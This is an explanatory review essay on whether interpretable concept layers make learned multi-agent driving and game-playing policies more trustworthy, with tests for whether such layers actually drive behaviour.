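# Do readable concept layers make learned multi-agent policies more trustworthy?

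## What is a concept layer, and what does it mean to trust a policy that has one?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number its designers have chosen to represent success. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the learned rule it uses to choose actions from observations, to increase the total reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents train in a shared environment, and each agent's results depend on what the others do. Researchers have applied MARL to games, teams of robots and automated driving.

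The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why it chose a particular action. Some researchers have therefore built policies with a concept layer, a stage inside the network that estimates variables whose meaning a person can state, such as "opponent within range" or "the other car will yield". Later stages use those estimates to choose the action. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to MARL so that a human expert could follow what a team of robots was doing and correct it. A concept layer plainly makes a policy easier to read, but it is much less obvious that it makes the policy more trustworthy.

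### Two cars and one gap

Car A, an automated car, is on a ramp and must join the highway before the ramp ends. Car B, also automated, is a little way behind in the lane that Car A must enter. In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021) posed this as a MARL problem, with learning cars on both the ramp and the through lane and human drivers around them.

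*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) gives a recent version in full. Each learning car receives its own position and velocity, plus the relative positions and velocities of up to four of the nearest vehicles within 150 metres. Its five actions are to change lane left, change lane right, accelerate, decelerate and hold its speed. The reward penalises collisions and late merges by ramp cars, gives a bonus for speed, and includes a term for the distance to the vehicle in front. Training maximises the sum of this reward over all the learning cars.

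The policy's behavior depends heavily on the weights in that sum. Schester and Ortiz (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their merging car 1,000 points for a successful merge and took away 100,000 or 1,000,000 for a collision, depending on fault. The total also covers the whole team, which matters because B may have to slow down to let A in. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) describes this as a conflict between the goals of the traffic as a whole and those of individual vehicles. None of these rewards refers to yielding, however. If B's policy learns to yield, it does so because yielding raised the score in training, and the network need not contain a variable named "yield".

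Car A also works from partial observation, since it receives B's position and speed but not B's next action. Schester and Ortiz write that a merging driver does not know whether the other traffic will let the car in, block it or ignore it, and has at most a few seconds to choose a speed. Even a visible change in B's speed is ambiguous because, as Teng and colleagues point out, a vehicle may slow down to yield or because of congestion ahead. A should go if B is yielding, but the gap may be about to close if B is braking for a queue.

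The standard mathematical model of such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In this model, described in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024), the world has a true state that no agent observes directly, all agents act simultaneously on their own local observations, and the team receives one shared reward. Because a single observation rarely resolves much uncertainty, an agent usually does better if it remembers earlier ones, for example two seconds of B's speed rather than one reading.

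A and B are a team in this sense only if the same training process shaped both of them. If a person or another company's software drives B, then A is a single learned vehicle and B's behaviour is part of A's surroundings. Teng and colleagues treat human-driven cars this way. Most research on explaining automated driving concerns single learned vehicles, and its findings do not necessarily apply to jointly trained teams.

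### What is left of the network after training

In a simulator, developers have access to the exact positions of both cars, their actions, and even their policies. On the road, car A has only its own sensors and perhaps a radio link. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses the full information while the policies are learning, then drops every component that depends on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach in cooperative MARL.

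One common version adds a critic, a separate network that receives the whole traffic scene and estimates how much reward the team will collect. These estimates guide updates to each car's policy during training, after which the cars drive without the critic.

Another version has each car estimate the value of its own possible actions, and combines the two estimates into a value for the team. The simplest combination is a sum:

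Q(team) ≈ Q(A) + Q(B)

A mixing network replaces the sum with a learned function, built so that a rise in either car's value never lowers the team's. If each car picks its own highest-valued action, the pair of actions therefore also has the highest team value. This scheme suits merging poorly, since A should accelerate if B brakes and brake if B accelerates. Amato notes that the method should fail where one agent's choice depends on what another does at the same moment. The cars need the mixing network only during training. Afterwards, each chooses actions using its own network.

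A concept layer can help people examine a deployed policy only if it is kept after training. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches its concepts to the step that divides the team's value among the agents. Zabounidis and colleagues put theirs inside the policy that every robot runs, and *Escaping Local Views* (2026) also uses concepts that belong to individual agents. A developer may learn from concepts in the value-sharing step how training distributed the credit, but a passenger in car A, or an investigator reading its logs after a crash, could not use them if that step was dropped after training. CARGO likewise trains with models of which car influences which, another aid to understanding, but leaves them out of the deployed policies.

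### From observation to concepts to action

A concept bottleneck is a concept layer that forms the only route from observation to action. In mathematical terms it is a composition of two functions. The function g turns an observation o into a list of concept estimates, and the function f turns those estimates into an action a:

a = f(g(o))

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. One of the paper's models graded arthritis in knee x-rays by first predicting ten clinical features, such as bone spurs. Another identified birds by first predicting 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The best versions matched ordinary networks on the x-rays and came close on the birds, and accuracy rose further when the researchers corrected some of the mispredicted concepts.

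Training on reward alone does not make a policy network's internal numbers match a label, so the training objective needs an extra term. Zabounidis and colleagues subtract a penalty for wrong concept estimates from the usual objective, and an expert function supplies the true values. A simulator could easily supply car A's label for "B will yield", because it records what B did next. On the road nobody supplies that label, so the car has only its estimate.

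Suppose car A's layer has three concepts: "B will yield" (a probability), "the gap is long enough" (1 for yes, 0 for no) and "seconds of ramp left". Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that f is very simple. It computes

score = 4 × (B will yield) + 2 × (gap long enough) − 0.5 × (seconds left) − 2

and the car accelerates if the score is positive and decelerates if it is negative. B is slowing down, and g estimates a 0.9 probability that it will yield. An engineer watching the simulation can tell that B is in fact braking for a queue, and overwrites that one value with 0.1.

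| Inside car A | Before | After the overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| B will yield | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gap long enough | 1 | 1 |
| Seconds of ramp left | 4 | 4 |
| Score | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Action | accelerate | decelerate |

This is an intervention. The engineer has changed one number between the two functions and run f again, leaving the observation and both functions unchanged. An intervention can correct a mistake or show how far the action depends on a given concept. It also helps locate errors. If car A pulls out in front of B when the logged value for "B will yield" is 0.9, the fault lies in the estimate, and f responded as expected to the value it received.

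Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not the thing in the world that the value describes. Setting "B will yield" to 0.9 does nothing to B. This distinction is clear with x-rays but easier to miss in traffic, because A's action changes B's next move, which then changes A's next observation.

The list of concepts matters as much as their accuracy. In a strict bottleneck, two situations with the same concept values lead to the same treatment, so a car without the concept "B will yield" would have to handle a polite driver and a traffic jam alike whenever the other two values agreed. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact for a single agent. Let ε be the largest difference in the value of any action between two situations that the concepts fail to separate. Then the best policy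 on those concepts falls short of the best possible policy by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. With γ at 0.9, the setting Schester and Ortiz used for their merging car, the limit is 200 times ε. That is a worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller. But it does show how a modest confusion can add up when an agent acts again and again on the same incomplete list.

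For this reason, designers often relax the bottleneck by adding a residual, an extra route that carries unlabelled information past the concepts to the later stages. Car A might then drive better, but the engineer's overwrite would change only part of what determines the action. Even without a residual, a unit that predicts a concept may also carry other information, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

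### Explanations that come after training

A researcher can also look for concepts in a trained network that has no such layer. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) calls this post-hoc interpretability, as opposed to the intrinsic interpretability of a built-in concept layer, and uses the linear probe as the main example. To probe car A, a researcher would record the activity of an internal layer over many merges and fit a linear formula that predicts "B will yield" from it. If the formula works on merges it was not fitted to, that layer carries information about yielding. Researchers have used such probes on AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, to find where in the network strategic concepts appear.

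A probe reads information from a layer of the network, but no later stage uses the probe's output, so overwriting that output would not change car A's action. The layer could also contain information about yielding that doesn't affect the action. And the probe may fit badly. When Koh and colleagues probed an ordinary bird-recognition network, the probe got 9.3 per cent of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 per cent for the bottleneck models.

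Post-hoc analysis can still produce important findings, and it needs no retraining or predefined list of concepts. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) extracted concepts from trained end-to-end driving models and found that learned correlations with no sound causal basis frequently affected the predictions. A built-in layer adds a way for a person to change a concept's value and have that change reach the action.

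### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Designers of concept layers often say that the layers promote trust, a word that covers several different things. The usual starting point for defining it is research on autopilots and industrial control. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust differs from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, for instance because there is no time to switch it on.

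People can trust and rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See therefore call for calibration, meaning that a person's trust should match what the system can do. On their account, more trust is an improvement only when the person trusted the system too little before.

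Trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call a model trustworthy to a contract, meaning some stated behaviour that people expect of it, if it is capable of keeping that contract. For the merging cars, "never enter a gap below a stated length" is a contract that a car could at least keep. "Never collide" would not work, because Schester and Ortiz report an earlier result that no controllers can rule out collisions in the two-car merge if the cars act separately and without coordination.

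People can trust an untrustworthy system or fail to trust a trustworthy one. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if trustworthiness causes it, which suggests testing it by secretly making the system worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. They mention a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy. A dashboard in car A that shows "B will yield: 90%" could easily have the same effect, whether or not the estimate is accurate.

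Appropriate reliance is a narrower concept still, and means relying on a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, case by case. Suppose a policy handles 95 of 100 merges well, and the safety driver supervising it never touches the controls. The driver ends up with a 95 per cent success rate but has caught none of the five bad merges. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of this behaviour and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely appropriately. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers have used the same measure, the number of times people follow a system's predictions, for both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

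Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of warranted trust. The first is the system's reasoning. A person must understand how the system actually reaches its decisions and find that this matches what they would accept as good reasoning for the task. The second is the system's behaviour in tests. Trust of this kind is trust in the evaluation, so it depends on whether the test situations resemble those in actual use. A concept layer might contribute to either source, which raises three questions.

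- Does the layer track behaviour? When "B will yield" stands at 0.9 and car A accelerates, that estimate should be part of what produced the acceleration.
- Does it help people? A safety driver who can read the concepts should catch more of the bad merges without interrupting the good ones.
- Does it count as safety evidence? An engineer or regulator would need to learn something from it about how the car will behave in traffic that nobody has tested.

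Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. For example, the layer in car A could reflect the policy's workings perfectly and still be useless to a safety driver, who has perhaps three seconds to read it.

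## Why might readable concepts make a team of learned agents safer to deploy?

Papers on concept layers for MARL often open with deployment. According to *Escaping Local Views*, the opaque representations inside learned policies "hinder adoption in high-stakes applications", and *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes the same complaint about safety-critical domains. Neither develops the point much further. Zabounidis and colleagues come closest to a full argument, which runs roughly as follows:

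1. When a policy is opaque, people cannot easily see its errors or the reasons for them.
2. In a team, one agent's errors make the errors of the others worse.
3. People who know a task think about it in concepts, such as "there is an obstacle ahead".
4. If every agent has a readable concept layer, people can find out which agent misjudged what, and correct it.
5. A team that people can inspect and correct is safer to deploy than one that they cannot.

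The best evidence that opacity hides errors comes from a single agent playing the video game Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents agents for nine Atari games. The agents list the objects on the screen, compute relations between them, such as distance and speed, and choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on those relations. The tree for Pong relied on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the opponent's paddle and the ball are nearly always at the same height.

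Ordinary deep networks had learned the same shortcut. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, both kinds of agent played only about as well as random. Yet importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles as relevant, which looked sensible. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agent could play both versions of the game.

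The readable agent had the fault too, but because it was readable, the researchers saw which test to run. A tester who thought of hiding the opponent would have caught the problem in either agent, but the high scores gave no reason to try. The readable agent also had advantages that a road vehicle would lack, because it received object positions directly from the game's memory and its last stage was a tree rather than a network.

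The claim that errors compound has much thinner support. Zabounidis and colleagues write that individual errors "are compounded and produce large errors in environment dynamics", but they did not vary one robot's errors and measure the effect on the others. More agents certainly bring more chances of error. If each of n agents misjudges the scene 5 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is

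1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about 10 per cent for two agents and 23 per cent for five. Compounding is a stronger claim, because one agent's mistake must make another's more likely or more costly. That could happen if car A cuts in late and car B, which never met late cut-ins during training, misreads the manoeuvre. But B might also just brake and absorb the mistake. A simulator could settle the matter for a given team if researchers corrupted one agent's concepts at a time, and then several together.

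Drivers and engineers almost certainly think in concepts, but it is less clear whether they can do so with as many concepts as a team of agents produces. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Zabounidis and colleagues had teams of small robots play a game of tag. Without a residual, each robot's concept layer had 13 outputs when there were two robots a side and 28 when there were five, so five defenders produce 140 numbers at every time step. An operator might need only two or three of these numbers, but would have to know which ones.

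Zabounidis and colleagues tested correcting the concept values, which often raised the win rate. But an algorithm with access to the true values made the corrections at every time step, so no person had to notice an error, identify the robot at fault and correct the value before the game moved on. None of the three MARL papers tests whether being correctable makes a team safer to deploy. They measure rewards and win rates in games where the worst outcome is a loss. People can also overwrite correct values, so being correctable doesn't make a team safer if the people who intervene are wrong more often than the policy.

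### The case for building interpretability in

The case for readable models also applies outside teams. Rudin argues that where decisions have serious consequences, as in bail hearings and medicine, developers should build models that people can follow instead of building an opaque model and explaining it with a second one. One reason is that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it reproduced the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. A person who knows only that the two agree 90 per cent of the time cannot tell whether they agree in a particular case.

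Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that already come as meaningful variables. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well in data from one Florida county. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance on a fixed dataset by at most 1 per cent, while interpreting the results let the team find faults in the data and improve the predictions significantly.

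Rudin therefore suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that the deployer must show that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. Rudin admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that the rule could drive companies away from useful work if regulators applied it too broadly.

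Rudin's argument applies only partly to merging cars. They meet one of her conditions, since their inputs in the simulated versions of the problem are positions and velocities rather than raw images. But a concept layer is much less transparent than a three-rule list, because the network that turns observations into concepts is still opaque, and usually so is the network that turns concepts into actions. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts do not make the decision process fully transparent. An engineer can see that car A's policy assigned 0.9 to "B will yield", but not why. Rudin's argument supports the part of a policy that people can follow, which in most concept-layer designs is one stage in the middle.

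### Reliability without explanation

The main rival view is reliabilism, which holds that a good record in proper tests justifies relying on a system even if no one understands it. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats reliabilism and interpretability by design as two challenges to the common practice of explaining opaque medical models after the fact.

Medicine gives reliabilists good examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons had a plausible theory behind radical mastectomy, that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, demanding an explanation can do harm, for instance if it leads a hospital to pick a readable model that misses more disease, and regulators should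 instead approve a system for the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for safety on race results rather than readable concepts. Its drone-racing policies were trained in simulation against a varied pool of opponents that included earlier versions of the same policies. Over 64,000 simulated four-drone races, they had half as many collisions as policies trained alone. In only four real races, at speeds of up to 22 metres per second, three drones flew against a five-time Swiss champion. The drones completed 92 per cent of the course on average, and the champion completed 58 per cent. These results are persuasive evidence of safety under those conditions, even without an account of what the network represents about its rivals.

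A policy's test record may not extend to other conditions. When Geles and colleagues raced copies of one policy against each other in groups of eight, twice as many as it had trained with, average completion fell from around 90 per cent to 56 per cent. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) traces the demand for interpretability to such gaps between what a test measures and what matters in use. Lipton points out that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose.

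Lipton's example of such a gap is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first would have given these patients low priority. A doctor who could read the model might well have noticed the problem. Reliabilists can answer that the model was right about death rates under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it for.

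That answer is fair, but it depends on somebody noticing that the task has changed. Grote holds that opacity is a problem where it threatens generalisation to new cases or the decisions that clinicians and machines make together. For merging cars, generalisation looks like the bigger worry, because traffic differs from road to road and a safety driver has no time to make decisions jointly with the car. The most plausible use of a concept layer is therefore during development, when engineers can look for shortcuts like the one in Pong and design tests around them. The decision to put the cars on the road would still depend mainly on the results of those tests.

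It is also unclear what "interpretable" means. Lipton distinguishes being able to work through a whole model by hand from being able to give each of its parts a plain meaning, and notes that even a decision tree can be too big to work through by hand. *Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further, arguing that the word has no precise sense when applied to algorithms. On this view, it usually stands in for another goal, such as justification or non-discrimination, and people would do better to discuss that goal directly.

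This seems good advice for the merging cars. Reducing collisions in unfamiliar traffic and helping engineers find faults sooner are different goals, and a concept layer might serve only one of them. Still, Lipton offers a reason not to drop the word altogether, which is that people tend to ask for interpretations when they cannot yet express what they want as a number. Considerate merging is an example, since nobody has a formula for it.

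### Studying the trained network directly

In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) prefer studying trained networks directly, with post-hoc methods, to building concepts into them. They argue that built-in designs such as concept bottlenecks are hard to scale to many agents or large models, often reduce performance, and miss emergent behaviour, which is patterns that arise from the agents' interaction and that no designer listed in advance. With direct methods, researchers can, for example, trace which internal components produce a decision, or shift the network's internal activity to favour a different goal. Poupart and colleagues suggest that shifting this activity might make a swarm more cooperative.

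Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Evidence from single agents goes against their objection that readable concepts reduce performance. Delfosse and colleagues' agents did at least as well as ordinary networks on all nine games, and *Prism* (2026) reports no measurable loss from adding a bottleneck to agents that play Go. But the Go agent won every game against GnuGo, so a stronger opponent might have revealed a loss. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their objects and relations do not capture the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Somebody has to think of each missing concept and add it, and every extra agent in a team increases the number of concepts needed.

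Defenders of built-in layers reply that explanations made after training may be unfaithful, and the importance maps for Pong are a clear case. Poupart and colleagues acknowledge interpretability illusions and the lack of any known true explanation against which to check a result. But importance maps are among the weaker direct methods. If a researcher alters activity inside the network and the action changes, that is causal evidence, much like the evidence from intervening on a concept. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* also contends that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding of a system and the accuracy of clinicians who work with it.

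Building a concept layer into a policy does not guarantee that the layer is faithful, because the decision can depend instead on a residual that bypasses the concepts, or on extra information inside a concept's value. The choice between a concept layer and direct analysis probably depends on what the designers know in advance. They already know that yielding matters in a merge, so a concept for it seems worth having. Direct analysis is better suited to finding what they did not think of.

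### When every car is right and the merge still fails

A team can fail even when no agent has misjudged anything, contrary to what the deployment argument assumes. Suppose cars A and B are level with each other, A on the ramp and B in the lane, with room for either to go first. Each car's concept layer correctly represents what the other car is doing at that moment. Both cars run the same policy, which is to accelerate if the other car is slowing and to slow down otherwise.

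| Moment | Each car's estimate of the other | Is it correct? | What each car does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holding its speed | yes | slows |
| 2 | slowing | yes | accelerates |
| 3 | accelerating | yes | slows |
| 4 | slowing | yes | accelerates |

The cars stay level until the ramp ends. Every entry in both logs is true, and each action would have made sense with a different partner, so an engineer would find no misjudgement in the logs. The engineer could still intervene successfully, but only by entering a false estimate. Changing A's estimate at moment 2 from "slowing" to "accelerating" would make A slow while B accelerates, and correct estimates would then keep them in those roles.

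The problem remains even with predictions such as "B will yield". Whether B yields depends on what B expects A to do, which depends on what A expects of B. There are two consistent outcomes, A first and B first, and in each one both cars' predictions come true. Neither car's layer determines which one occurs. A convention such as "the car already in the lane goes first" could, but both cars have to follow it.

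Joint training can produce such a convention without leaving it in readable form in either policy. In one comparison by Geles and colleagues, drones that had trained together avoided each other almost perfectly because they had settled on complementary racing lines. When copies of just one of those policies raced each other, average completion dropped to about 60 per cent, even though the policy itself had not changed. A manufacturer that updated car A's software but not car B's could break a convention in the same way, and no concept in either car would show that it was broken.

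The robot tag game has a similar problem. Each defender has a "Target" concept for the attacker it should pursue, and the concept's training label is initially the nearest attacker. Two defenders can therefore both be correct in targeting the same attacker, which leaves the other one free. The defenders won less often when Zabounidis and colleagues forced them to have the same target.

Researchers have had to look beyond individual agents' readings to learn about joint behaviour. Grupen overwrote concepts to test whether a team had learned to coordinate, which helped expose "lazy" agents that leave the work to their teammates. *Escaping Local Views* pools all the agents' concepts and computes how much weight each agent gives to each teammate, though it illustrates these weights with a single simulated battle. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains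 policies after training by summarising what the whole team does, and these summaries helped participants in user studies. For the merging cars, designers could add a shared concept, "A goes first". Both cars would have to give it the same value, which would require either a radio link or a convention that every car on the road had learned.

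## How can one test whether a concept layer tracks behaviour?

Suppose car A's log shows "B will yield: 0.9" and then an acceleration. The estimate may have caused the acceleration, or B's falling speed may have caused both through separate routes in the network. In the second case, car A would have accelerated whatever the estimate was. The log looks the same either way, so an engineer has to experiment on the policy to find out which explanation is right.

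*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before acting, and distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. An observer can assess behavioural faithfulness from the recorded reasons and actions alone. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the reasons to lie on the causal path to the action, and establishing that takes interventions.

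The tests below use the notation from the merging example. The concept estimates are c = g(o), the residual (if there is one) carries r, and the action is a = f(c, r).

### Concept accuracy

The simplest test compares the estimates with the truth:

accuracy = share of time steps at which the estimate equals the true value

For a concept that is a quantity, such as a distance, researchers usually report the average squared error instead.

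High accuracy can mean very little if one value is much more common than the others. If B yields in 95 per cent of merges, a layer that always predicts "yes" is 95 per cent accurate. The same problem arises in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent never steps on many of the squares, so a probe could score well by always predicting "never". *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses the macro F1 score, which gives rare values the same weight as common ones.

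Even a fair accuracy score concerns only g, the stage that produces the estimates. It gives no information about whether f uses them.

### Causal effect

An intervention on one concept tests f. If c′ is the list of concepts after the overwrite, then

flip rate = share of time steps at which f(c′, r) ≠ f(c, r)

In an example with invented numbers, two merging policies, X and Y, are both 95 per cent accurate at estimating whether B will yield. Flipping the estimate changes X's action in 90 per cent of cases and Y's in 2 per cent. The last row assumes that wrong estimates affect the action as often as right ones.

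| In 1,000 merging decisions | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 950 | 950 |
| Actions that change if the estimate is flipped | 900 | 20 |
| Wrong estimates | 50 | 50 |
| Actions that change if an engineer corrects the wrong estimates | 45 | 1 |

The accuracy test does not distinguish X from Y. An engineer who corrected every mistake in Y's estimates would change one action in 1,000, and a log of those estimates would mostly describe something the car did not act on.

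Still, 2 per cent may not be a bad result. If 980 of the merges had gaps long enough for A to go whether or not B yielded, a sensible policy would ignore yielding in those cases, so the engineer should calculate the rate separately for tight gaps. Y might also have a second concept, such as "B is slowing", that carries the same information. Flipping only one of them would then have little effect, and the engineer would need to flip both.

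The Go-playing agent in *Prism* assigns each position to one of a set of numbered concepts. The researchers took 500 positions, replaced each position's assigned concept with five alternatives in turn, and found that the move changed in 69.4 per cent of the 2,500 trials. They also report a very small p-value against the hypothesis that concepts have no effect on moves. Y's 20 changed actions would also refute that hypothesis, so the 69.4 per cent is much more informative than the p-value.

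A flip rate treats every overwrite as equally likely, which matters for deciding when a person should check the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a related score called responsiveness, which weights each overwrite by the model's estimated probability that a person would enter that value. The benchmark's procedure triggers a correction request only if the score exceeds 0.2. If car A assigns "B will yield" a probability of 0.9, a correction to "no" has a weight of only 0.1, so the procedure would not trigger a request for that concept alone. It would miss the error in the earlier queue example, where the estimate was confident and wrong.

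### Direction of effect

A policy could have a high flip rate and still brake whenever its layer reads "B will yield". The next test therefore asks whether the change is the one that a person would expect from the label:

direction = P(accelerate, with "B will yield" set to 1) − P(accelerate, with it set to 0)

The result should be positive, and it should be large wherever yielding ought to determine what the agent does. Zabounidis and colleagues ran this test on the "Range" concept in their game of robot tag. When they forced it to 1, meaning the opponent was close enough to tag, the probability that a robot would try to tag rose sharply.

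The Sokoban study tested a more demanding prediction, about behaviour over a whole episode. The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added signals to the agent's internal activity that represented "never step here" along the short route and a move towards the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. An agent that had stopped working would therefore fail, although it would pass a test that required only a change in behaviour. Interventions at the network's first layer succeeded in 94.6 per cent of cases when the researchers steered the agent's own path, and in 56.2 per cent when they steered the path of a box.

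Overwriting concepts with incorrect values is also useful. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) measures how much correct values help an image classifier and how much incorrect values harm it, on the reasoning that a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to either. The paper calls the result responsiveness and warns against treating it as a direct measure of leakage.

The direction test cannot distinguish a concept from a closely related one. If the unit labelled "B will yield" actually tracks "B is slowing", setting it to 1 will still make car A accelerate. Some concepts also have no obvious direction to predict. With two seconds of ramp left, a driver might reasonably speed up or stop.

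### Sufficiency

The fourth test reverses the procedure. It holds the concepts fixed and changes everything else:

sufficiency = share of time steps at which f(c, r′) = f(c, r)

r′ is a residual taken from another scene with the same concept values. If swapping it in changes the action, the action depends on something the concepts leave out. Policy Y would probably score badly, because a residual from a scene in which B brakes for a queue could change what the car does while every readable value stays the same. A strict bottleneck scores 100 per cent automatically because it has no residual, but this does not rule out leakage, the extra information that a concept's value can carry beyond its label.

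An alternative is to build a second policy that uses only the concepts and count how often the two agree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) calls this fidelity:

fidelity = (number of states in which both policies choose the same action) / (number of states)

Rudin's objection to average agreement also applies here, since two merging policies might agree in 98 per cent of states but disagree whenever the gap is tight.

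*Breaking the Chain* (2026) combines sufficiency with intervention in a study of language models that produce an intermediate result and then a decision. It first checks whether the decision is the one the intermediate result implies. It then changes the intermediate result and checks whether the new decision follows from the new value. A model can pass the first check by taking a shortcut from the input that happens to give the same answer, so the stricter score counts only cases that pass both checks. Policy Y would often pass the first and fail the second. To use this method on car A, engineers would have to write down which action each combination of concepts implies, and they may not know this when f is learned.

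### Stability under distribution shift

A layer may pass all of these tests in the simulator and fail on the road. The fifth test repeats them under new conditions and records the difference:

change = score in the new conditions − score in the training conditions

Error should be measured separately for each concept, because an average can hide differences between them. When Zabounidis and colleagues moved a strict-bottleneck policy from simulation to real robots, its error on "Range" stayed at about 4 per cent, while its error on the attackers' strategy rose from 7 to 53 per cent. In a team, a software update to car B also changes the conditions for car A.

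The flip rate and the sufficiency score are practical to use on road data because neither needs true labels, which are missing there. An engineer can record observations on the road, run f again with altered values, and count the changes. But none of these scores covers a shift that was not tested.

### Why a fall in reward is ambiguous

Many researchers measure the effect on reward instead of the effect on the action. According to Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the common way to score an explanation is to remove whatever it marks as critical and see how far the agent's performance falls. Grupen uses a version for concepts in multi-agent policies:

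effect = average total reward with the policy's own estimates − average total reward after the overwrite

One can test a concept layer by overwriting its values and measuring the change in reward. This is useful for teams because the shared reward reflects any harm to the other agents. But when the values are replaced with zero, the simplest choice, a fall in reward has two possible explanations. The policy may have relied on the information that was overwritten, or its later stages may have produced a poor action because their input was unlike anything in training.

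Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this happens easily even when every replacement value is a familiar one. Suppose a network has two internal numbers, and in normal use the pair always falls inside a circle of radius r around some centre. The points (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre, are both on the edge. Take the first number from one and the second from the other, and the result is (r, r), which lies at a distance of

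√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

and so falls outside the circle. For car A, the equivalent would be "B will yield: 0.9" next to a gap that is closing fast. Each value is ordinary, but the pair may never have occurred in training.

Some unfamiliar inputs are harmless because the unusual part has no effect on the later stages. Others activate pathways in the network that normal inputs never use. Grant and colleagues show with constructed examples that such a pathway can even produce the behaviour the experimenter expected, so a successful intervention may seem to confirm a false account of how the network normally works.

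*Escaping Local Views* reports that a team of learned agents won every episode of a simulated battle when left unmodified. The team won none when the researchers fixed one of its learned concepts at 0, and 60 per cent when they fixed it at 1. The win rate would fall like this if the concept were useful, because a useful concept has to vary during the battle and fixing it at either value destroys information, but it would also fall if the network broke down whenever one of its inputs stopped changing.

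Prism's second experiment replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a particular concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4 per cent of positions, this cut the win rate from 100 to 51.8 per cent. But random moves at important moments lose games whether or not the concept produced the original moves. The experiment shows which moments matter, but the 69.4 per cent flip rate is better evidence of what the concepts do.

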